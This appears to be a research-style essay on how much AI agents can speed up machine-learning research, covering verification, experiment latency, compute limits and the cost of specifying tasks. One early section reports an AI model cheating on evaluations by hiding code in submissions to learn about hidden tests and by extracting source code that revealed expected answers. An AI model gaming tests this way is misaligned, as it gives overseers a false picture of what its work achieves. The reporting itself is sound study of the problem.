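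A person who delegates work to an AI agent doesn't have to be able to judge every possible piece of work. If she can't tell whether a program is correct, she can ask for a simpler one. She can also ask a second agent to look for faults, because a fault may be hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, if a program is meant to filter out bad web pages, one good page that it deletes is enough to show a fault. This approach works well for code, where a fault usually shows up as a wrong output on some input. It works less well for a claim about why a model improved, since there may be no single observation that would expose the error. Each rejected attempt also requires another round of checking, so asking for clearer work takes time even when it succeeds.

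### Passing the check without doing the job

An easy check can also measure the wrong thing. METR examined this after a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. In METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes.

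Only four of these 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, or about a third of the time the original work took. A developer who only had to make these fixes would have a speedup of about 3x, before counting the time to write instructions and review the code. The sample is tiny, the model is now old, and METR's staff made the estimates by comparing each submission with the original human solution. Both projects have unusually high standards, so a researcher's throwaway script might need less fixing.

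A larger study found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix real bugs in open-source software. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to three projects they help maintain, including scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the submissions that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their own decisions. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, because the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

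Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found in July 2026 that tests taken from pull requests sometimes reject valid solutions, because a developer wrote them to confirm one change, not to define every acceptable answer. Even a fast check fails Wei's low-noise condition if it has this fault.

The problem gets worse when a model exploits weaknesses in a check. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies to improve its score. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model evaluated in June 2026, had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

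METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends on what it does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Based on Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believes Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so the highest number probably reflects the tests more than the work Sol could do.

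Results that pass an imperfect check are more likely to be wrong when the task is difficult. Suppose a check accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones, and an agent keeps trying until something passes. If 20% of its attempts are correct, about 83% of the work it hands over will be correct. If only 1% are correct, that falls to about 17%. Retrying gives the agent more chances to find a correct solution, but also more chances for a wrong one to be accepted.

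Training can add to this pressure, because a model rewarded for passing a check is also rewarded for exploiting it, unless somebody notices. METR warned in 2025 that optimizing models against automatic scores might encourage this behavior without making them more useful. A quick check therefore speeds up the work most when it is also hard to fool, which can't be judged from how long it takes to run.

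### The people who do the checking

If software can't be trusted to do all the checking, people have to do some of it, and their time is limited. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, builds an economic model around the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* summarizes their argument as saying that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, and that the shortage of people who can verify it limits how much the economy gains. The delegation formula has the same limit for a single task, since the speedup in human attention can't exceed h/c.

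*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software, covering 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, with AI's help. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09x. The paper also compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose use hadn't changed as a control. This comparison gives a more cautious estimate of AI's effect, 1.46x. Developers chose when to start, so even this figure could partly reflect other changes in how they worked.

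Review came under strain. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1x while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5x, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The company responded mainly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

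About half of all pull requests received a person's approval with no comment, and this share did not change. Much of the company's gain in speed may therefore have come from checking less carefully rather than faster. The effect on code quality is unclear. The share of pull requests that engineers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they warn that these measures miss some defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. Even with the automation, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a merge.

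There is some evidence that people are also reviewing ML code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source projects for AI research and development. Pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely to get a review from someone other than their author, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not a pull request had such traces. They may be paying less attention, but wordier code would also lower this number. Only 17% of pull requests had traces of AI use by the end of the study period, and some of the rest probably contain AI-written code that left no trace.

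Software teams disagree about whether people need to review code written by AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and contrasts it with the view that people must remain accountable at every step. Catalini and his co-authors call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", because two systems that share the same assumptions can make the same mistakes. This objection is strongest when one model only reads another's work and gives an opinion. It is weaker when the reviewing agent has to produce a failing test, because a person can run the test and see the result.

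Catalini also worries about where future reviewers will come from. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, and AI is taking over much of the work that beginners used to learn from. An ML team that gave all its routine debugging to agents might save time for several years before noticing that fewer of its members could tell when an agent was wrong.

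## How far do slow experiments limit the speedup?

Even a result that is easy to check may take weeks to arrive. This wait, called feedback latency, can make up most of a project's elapsed time.

### One cycle of work and waiting

In the duplicate-page project, the researcher gets her quickest feedback from unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of code. A test that the filter deletes one of two identical pages finishes in seconds. Training a small model on the filtered text takes hours. If the results look good, her company might use the filter in a pretraining run, the weeks-long first stage in which a large model learns from a huge body of text.

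Suppose one cycle of a researcher's project starts with four hours of her own work, in which she reads the last result, chooses the next change and writes the code. A six-hour training run follows, so the cycle takes ten hours. If AI makes her work 10 times faster, it takes 24 minutes and the cycle takes 6.4 hours. The speedup is 10x in her working time but only 10/6.4, or 1.56x, in elapsed time. Even if her work took no time, the run would still take six hours, so speeding up her work alone can't shorten the cycle by more than a factor of 10/6, or 1.67x.

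The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. Let f be the fraction of the original time that goes to the part AI speeds up, and let k be the factor by which AI speeds it up. That part now takes f/k of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − f, so

speedup in elapsed time = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

As k grows, f/k shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). In the example f is 0.4, which gives the limit of 1.67x. The same four hours of work lead to very different speedups depending on the wait that follows:

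| What the researcher waits for | Length of the wait | Elapsed-time speedup if the human work is 10x faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | 10 seconds | 9.9x | About 1,400x |
| Small training run | 6 hours | 1.56x | 1.67x |
| Pretraining run | 3 weeks | 1.01x | 1.01x |

Companies spend much longer than four hours preparing for a real pretraining run, so AI can shorten the whole project by more than the last row suggests.

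The limit of 1.67x also assumes that somebody starts the next step as soon as a run ends, but in practice there is often a delay. If the researcher starts work at 9 a.m., her run begins at 1 p.m. and ends at 7 p.m., after she has gone home, so she completes one cycle a day. With AI, the run begins at 9:24 a.m. and ends at 3:24 p.m., which leaves time to launch another before the evening and complete two cycles a day. An agent that read each result and launched the next experiment could work through the night and complete almost four. Both speedups exceed 1.67x because they also come from cutting idle time. The agent's speedup depends on it choosing the next experiment well, which is harder than writing the code for it.

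### What researchers expected from abundant help

In March 2024, Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about an extreme version of this situation. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes the scenario, in which 30 AI copies replace each employee. The copies have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labor. Its computing power keeps growing at the usual rate.

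Most of the five said the main constraint is the time experiments take to run. Forethought summarizes their estimates as AI progress becoming 2 to 20 times faster overall. By Amdahl's law, a limit of 2x means the part nobody can speed up takes half of the original time, and a limit of 20x means it takes a twentieth.

Forethought also asked how much faster the experiments themselves would go if AI labor removed all bugs, designed them better or made them smaller wherever possible:

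| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x to 3x | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x |
| 2 | 3.3x | 1.5x to 2x | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs |
| 3 | 20x | 2x to 5x | 2x to 4x | 10x |
| 4 | 2.5x to 10x | 2x to 5x | 2x to 5x | Very large, no figure given |
| 5 | 3x to 10x | 1.05x | 1.1x to 1.15x | 1.15x to 1.2x |

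The researchers agreed more about the constraint than about how to get around it. Their estimates of the speedup from smaller experiments range from 1.05x to 10x. These are guesses by five people whom Forethought found through its own contacts, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

The interviews also suggest that small experiments will gain more than large ones, because writing the code takes up most of their time. Amdahl's law implies the same. If a ten-minute run followed the four hours of human work, making that work 10 times faster would cut elapsed time by a factor of about 7.4.

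AI agents in 2024 were far from Forethought's scenario. That year, Wijk and colleagues compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a benchmark of ML research tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time and did better with eight. The comparison now depends more on the type of task. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) summarizes results that AI companies published that year. The companies' models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

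### Ways to shorten the wait

Researchers can get around this limit by running experiments in parallel, making them shorter or needing fewer of them, but each option has a drawback.

Running experiments in parallel saves time but uses more computing power. Suppose each training run takes six hours, and training worked before eight recent code changes but now fails. To find which change broke it, a researcher could test the version halfway through, then the middle of whichever half contains the fault, and so on. This takes three runs, or 18 hours. Testing all seven intermediate versions at once takes six hours, but if each run needs one machine, it uses 42 machine-hours instead of 18. Parallel testing works here because she can list the useful experiments in advance. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that some improvements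 to AI software may have to happen in sequence, in which case even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to wait for results.

A proxy experiment is a smaller run that takes less machine time and stands in for a full test. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, only one of which works, and a full test of each takes six machine-hours. Testing all ten takes 60 machine-hours. If a half-hour proxy passes the good idea 80% of the time and each bad idea 20% of the time, she spends five machine-hours on proxies and then tests an average of 2.6 ideas in full, for a total of about 21. However, there is a 20% chance that she discards the good idea without knowing it.

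Early stopping means ending a run once its first results look hopeless. If she stops half of her six-hour runs after two hours, the average run takes four hours. Combined with the faster human work, this raises the speedup on her cycle from 1.56x to about 2.3x. But she may lose ideas that start slowly and finish well. Someone also has to watch the runs, though agents can now do much of that.

Researchers need fewer runs if they choose experiments better. One of Forethought's interviewees thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case more careful selection could help a lot. Another thought many people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do.

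An agent can shorten the run itself by speeding up the training code. If it doubles the code's speed, the six-hour run takes three hours, the cycle takes 3.4 hours and the speedup rises to 2.9x. But this work takes the agent time, and a careless change can alter what the model learns. The possible gain may also be small. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. Amdahl's law applies to computing power as well as time, because if training has two necessary parts whose computing requirements add up, improving one is eventually limited by the other.

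### When small results don't carry over

Proxy experiments work only if small models predict how large ones will behave. Some techniques help much only at a large scale, so a researcher who tested them only on tiny models might drop them. One of Forethought's interviewees cited generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes, such as images, and another tries to spot them. The same researcher suggested that training on people's ratings of a model's answers might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but relatively small gains otherwise.

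Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for pretraining by about 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x a year for frontier models, the largest of their time. Over five years, these rates would compound to about 8x and 98x, so small experiments would have missed most of the progress. Another possible explanation, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that AI companies were building ever larger models and so may have looked for improvements that work at large scale. If so, researchers who looked for improvements to small models might find more than the historical rate suggests.

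A result from small models can also fail to hold at larger scale, as when the result of Anthropic's automated safety project didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A researcher can reduce this risk by testing an idea at several model sizes and checking whether the benefit grows or shrinks. But each extra size requires another run, and Ho and Whitfill note that testing whether an improvement holds at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organizations can afford.

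### Slow runs and scarce computers

An experiment may be late because the run is slow or because it had to wait for a free computer. Ten independent six-hour experiments take 30 hours if a researcher has enough computers to run two at a time, 18 hours with twice as many computers, and six hours with enough to run all ten at once. After that, more computers help only if she can split a single run across them.

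Faster coding can worsen the shortage of computing power, because it produces more experiments for the same computers to run. Anthropic writes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses computing power. One of Forethought's interviewees said in 2024 that there was already a backlog of experiments. Running the agents also takes chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

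Experiments already take most of the computing power used for research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of it for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for the final training runs of models it released. The 90% share doesn't prove that researchers had too little computing power, but interviews suggest that companies are short of it. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Ten described a trade-off between using limited computing power for internal research and using it to serve customers. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

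### Can more labor make up for fewer computers?

Economists disagree about how well research labor, human or AI, can substitute for computing power. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in a company's ratio of computing power to labor when their relative price changes by 1%. Adding labor to a fixed stock of computers can increase progress only up to a limit if σ is below 1, but without limit if σ is 1 or more.

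Let K be a company's computing power and L its research labor, both as multiples of today's level, and let a be the weight on computing power. The usual formula is

pace of progress = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If computing power stays at K = 1, the formula becomes 1/(a + (1 − a)/L), which is Amdahl's law with L in place of k. In the ten-hour cycle, a is 0.6.

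Epoch AI has argued that the speedup of AI research may have a fairly low ceiling, citing as an example an estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that this value would cap AI software progress at about 6 times today's pace if the two inputs have equal weight. It argues that σ is higher in AI research, most likely between 0.83 and 1. An AI company can learn from small models, whereas a washing machine factory can't learn much from a miniature production line. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same computers.

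A skeptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Forethought answers that the number of these the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against a hard limit, but it doesn't show how much faster algorithms would have improved with more large experiments. Forethought's range also rests partly on its judgment that a ceiling below 30x is implausible. Its own interviewees were less optimistic, estimating a speedup of 2x to 20x from 900 times the labor, which with equal weights corresponds to σ between 0.5 and a little over 0.9.

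Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies' research computing power per employee rose by an even larger factor. This gives σ = 2.58, which means that labor and computing power substitute for each other easily. Whitfill and Wu then counted the number of experiments near the size of each company's largest models instead of raw computing power. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labor would be useless without more large experiments.

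The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used a third as much computing power as training at every company in every year. The 90% estimate for OpenAI implies a very different ratio, although the two sources may define research differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong if it changed over time.

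With computing power fixed and equal weights, the formula gives very different results for these values of σ:

| σ | Where the value comes from | Pace with 2x the labor | Pace with 1,000x the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting large experiments (rounded) | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | Amdahl's law | 1.33x | 2x | 2x |
| About 0.7 | US manufacturing | 1.38x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
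| 0.83 | Low end of Forethought's range | 1.40x | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | High end of Forethought's range | 1.41x | 32x | None |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting raw computing power | 1.47x | 330x | None |

The speedup also depends on the weights of labor and computing power. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes to computing. If σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of two-thirds, 10 times the labor speeds up progress by only about 2.2x, while 10 times the computing power speeds it up by 4.6x. The 4.6x figure is close to a guess by a Google DeepMind researcher, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, that the company's Gemini program would go about five times faster with 10 times the computing power.

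### Is AI progress feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues leave open which of these values of σ is right and calculate how much AI models would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computers. They find that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI capability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

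They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff poll suggests that researchers became 4 times as productive over that period (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They think 4x is too high, which would put the true gain per point even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average, and they believe the gain per point has been rising. AI could also speed up research a great deal without passing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

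The calculation uses rough values and doesn't settle whether experiments are the main bottleneck. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists list experiments, training data and computing power for training as possible bottlenecks, and judge that the evidence isn't "overwhelming" for any of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) also accepts that experiments could hold back AI progress, but leaves a full treatment to future research.

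Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they improve AI software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. With equal weights on labor and computing power, doubling labor speeds up progress 1.33x if extra labor can at most double it, and 1.47x if there is no ceiling. A survey might not detect that difference, because managers are unlikely to estimate their own progress that precisely. An experiment with a much larger change in labor would distinguish the two cases better, and AI agents may make one affordable, as long as their computing power isn't taken from the researchers' own experiments.

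## What does it cost to explain a task to an AI system?

Specification cost, the term s in the delegation formula, is the human time it takes to state a task well enough for another person or an AI system to do it. Unlike waiting for a training run, specifying a task takes the researcher's attention.

### Why explaining takes time

Part of the work of explaining a task is deciding what one wants. In the duplicate-page project, the instruction "delete near-duplicates" doesn't specify whether two news reports of the same event count as duplicates, or whether to keep the longer copy or the older one. If the researcher wrote the filter herself, she would face the same choices, but she could make them as she went, with real pages in front of her. When she delegates, she has to make them in advance or let the agent guess.

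Liang points out that a goal can take one sentence to state and still leave many choices open. For example, someone who asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year can check the result in the accounts, but may then find that the app is legally dubious or stops earning after six months. Similarly, a researcher who asks for a higher arithmetic score may realize only when she sees the new model that she won't accept slower answers in exchange.

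The rest of the effort goes into supplying context that the agent lacks. The researcher may know that the filter has to skip one folder because a benchmark uses its pages, but the reason is in an old chat thread. Her team may also have unwritten conventions, such as keeping old settings working so that colleagues can rerun last year's experiments. Unlike tacit knowledge, she could write all of this down if she thought of it.

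### The break-even point

By the delegation formula, the longest explanation worth giving is

break-even s = h − c/p

If checking and retrying alone take longer than the task would by hand, no explanation is short enough.

Suppose the researcher wants to change one term of the loss so that it ignores padding, the filler that makes short texts as long as long ones. She knows the code and could do this in 12 minutes. To delegate it, she would have to tell the agent which of three similar functions the current runs use, that an old evaluation script relies on the same function, and that the logged values must stay comparable with last month's. A colleague who joined last week would need 90 minutes by hand, mostly to find these things out. He can explain less, because he knows less, so the agent fails more often and he takes longer to check its work. With illustrative numbers:

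| | Researcher who knows the code | New colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand (h) | 12 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Explaining (s) | 8 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Checking one attempt (c) | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected human time with the agent | 13 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Speedup in human attention | 0.92x | 2.7x |
| Break-even s | 7 minutes | 60 minutes |

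The researcher loses time even though her agent has better information than her colleague's and she checks its work faster than he does. Even an agent that never failed would only match the 12 minutes she takes to do the task herself. The colleague gains a lot, but his 2.7x speedup may be an overestimate, because he doesn't know about the old evaluation script and wouldn't notice if the agent broke it.

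The same explanation saves much more time on a larger job. Rewriting the whole loss module takes the researcher four hours by hand. With the AI, she still spends 8 minutes explaining the context, plus 10 minutes describing the new design and 20 minutes checking each attempt. If each attempt has the same 0.8 chance of success, she spends 43 minutes on average, a speedup of 5.6x.

A commenter on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* makes a related argument about people. Experienced workers who already had the context for a task did it 5 to 18 times faster than others. The commenter thinks a gap this large appears only when someone applies months of context to a task of ten minutes or an hour. On a month-long task, the commenter estimates, a capable newcomer might take two months, or six in a difficult field. These are guesses, but they fit the arithmetic above, in which the time spent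 on context is mostly fixed and so matters most for short tasks.

### A trial with developers who knew their code

The formula predicts the smallest gains on short tasks in familiar code. METR ran a randomized trial on such tasks, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers in the trial regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it. The projects were on average about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and most had strict standards for new code.

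Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they defined the tasks before the flip, they couldn't appear more productive with AI by splitting the same work into more pieces.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. They were allowed to use AI on 136 of them and not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task, including any changes after another developer's review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

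Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This is a speedup of 0.84x in working time. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by the developers' own forecasts the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% figure corrects for this. Nobody had predicted a slowdown on average:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
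|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how AI changed the total time, and months of using it did little to correct them.

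### Why the developers lost time

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, using surveys, interviews and 143 hours of screen recordings that they labeled by hand. They found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, unclear evidence on ten, and evidence against the other six. The five likely causes correspond roughly to terms in the delegation formula:

| Likely cause | Evidence | Effect in the formula |
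|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the project | The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar | Lower h |
| Implicit context | Developers said that AI lacked undocumented knowledge of the code | Higher s or lower p |
| Large, complex projects | Developers described stray edits and new errors | Lower p |
| Unreliable AI | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions | Lower p, so more checking |
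| Excessive optimism | Developers expected to save time and still believed afterward that they had | Delegating past the break-even point |

The developers' optimism helps explain how a slowdown was possible. They were free to ignore the AI, so if they had judged each task correctly, they would have used it only where it saved time.

As in the loss example, developers saw more benefit from AI on unfamiliar work. One who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a specialized part of a project, saw no way for an agent to do better there.

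Implicit context was harder to convey. One developer described a line of code that had to stay for an unusual case of backward compatibility. The people on the project knew about the data that made the line necessary, but the AI system lacked this information, and the developer found such knowledge very hard to put into a prompt.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Becker and colleagues collected familiarity ratings for only the later half of the tasks, and they warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. The evidence also can't separate time spent explaining a task from time lost to poor output. In the labeled recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, which would be necessary even with perfect instructions.

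In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls submitting well-scoped tasks and leaving out large, open-ended ones that were harder to specify, although AI might have helped more with those. If others did the same, the developers had mostly decided what they wanted before timing began, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of missing context than about the time it takes to decide what one wants.

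### The 2026 follow-up

METR began another trial in August 2025, when developers had better tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the earlier trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). These are speedups of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include no effect.

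METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Leaving out such tasks removes the largest speedups from the data, so METR thinks its speedup estimates are probably too low.

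Other problems make the size of the error hard to judge. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when a coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Other developers ran several agents at once and couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken.

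The 19% slowdown therefore shouldn't serve as an estimate for current agents, and even for early 2025 it is less certain than it looks. *Modelling Variation in the METR Uplift Study* reanalyzes the data, assuming that results would vary between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, a new trial could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, and the probability of an average slowdown is between 66% and 79%.

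The gap between belief and measurement is more likely to hold up. In METR's early 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025. METR's trial was running that spring, and AI was slowing its developers down. The two groups differed, and value is not the same as speed, but both results suggest caution about anyone's sense of whether explaining a task to AI was worth the effort.

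The effect of familiarity may also last as AI improves, since it depends partly on h being small and not only on AI being weak. Better agents raise p and may need less explanation, but they can save at most 12 minutes on a 12-minute job.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask people to give up AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup over the older model. Because METR gave everyone the same task, the pilot leaves out most of the work of deciding on a task and recalling a project's history.

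### Does explaining grow with the size of the task?

If context were the whole of specification cost, explaining would become trivial on large projects. Liang's "novelty bottleneck" is an argument that it won't. The model treats a task as a series of E decisions, of which a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) are novel, or hard for the agent to predict. A person has to specify each novel decision. The person also verifies the output, corrects errors and breaks the task into pieces, and Liang assumes that each of these costs grows in proportion to E. Total human effort is then

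H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and breaking up the task. A task twice as large takes twice the human effort. Better agents shrink the number in brackets but don't change the proportion.

Liang concedes that this is close to bookkeeping, because if four kinds of effort are each proportional to the size of the task, their total must be too. The bolder claim is that human effort either stays a small constant because the agent handles everything, or grows in proportion to the task's size because each decision still takes some effort.

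Liang also ran simulations with different settings. One unit is the effort of making a decision without AI, and the breakdown below follows from the settings:

| Task and agent | Specifying | Verifying | Correcting | Total per decision | Speedup in human attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% novel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 2.7x |
| 30% novel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.2x |
| 80% novel | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 | 0.5x |
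| 30% novel, more capable agent | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 2.8x |

Liang chose these values rather than measuring them, so the speedups aren't forecasts. But the second and fourth rows illustrate the bottleneck. The more capable agent nearly eliminates corrections, while specifying the task takes as much effort as before and now makes up five-sixths of the total.

Liang thinks the model explains the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, because the tasks were novel to the AI systems and specifying and verifying them took more time than the AI saved. This is plausible, but the trial didn't measure novelty. An agent that often made mistakes on routine decisions would also have slowed the developers down.

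Liang considers how the conclusion changes if each assumption fails. If the agent can predict a decision correctly 70% of the time, the effort of explaining the task falls but stays proportional to the task's size. If one instruction settles many decisions, as "keep every old setting working" does, the effort may drop by a large factor, but Liang expects it to keep growing almost in proportion to the task's size.

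Exploratory work is harder to explain, because people find out what they want from partial results and have to stay involved throughout. For example, a researcher who sees that data filtering hurts a model's arithmetic has to make a decision she couldn't have explained on the first day.

Liang thinks the assumption most likely to fail is that the agent doesn't learn during a task. Suppose the chance that a decision is novel is 1 for the first decision, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A task of 100 decisions would then need about 5 explanations and a task of 1,000 about 7.5, so ten times the work would take only about 1.4 times the explaining. If the chance stayed at 10%, the two tasks would need 10 and 100 explanations.

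Liang argues that no current system learns this way, because agents add to the text they are working from but don't change their underlying model. That may not matter much for conventions, since an agent that has read a rule once can usually apply it for the rest of the job. The prediction that effort is strictly proportional therefore seems doubtful for engineering in a single codebase, and more plausible for research in which each result raises a choice that nobody had thought about.

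### Who makes the decisions in practice

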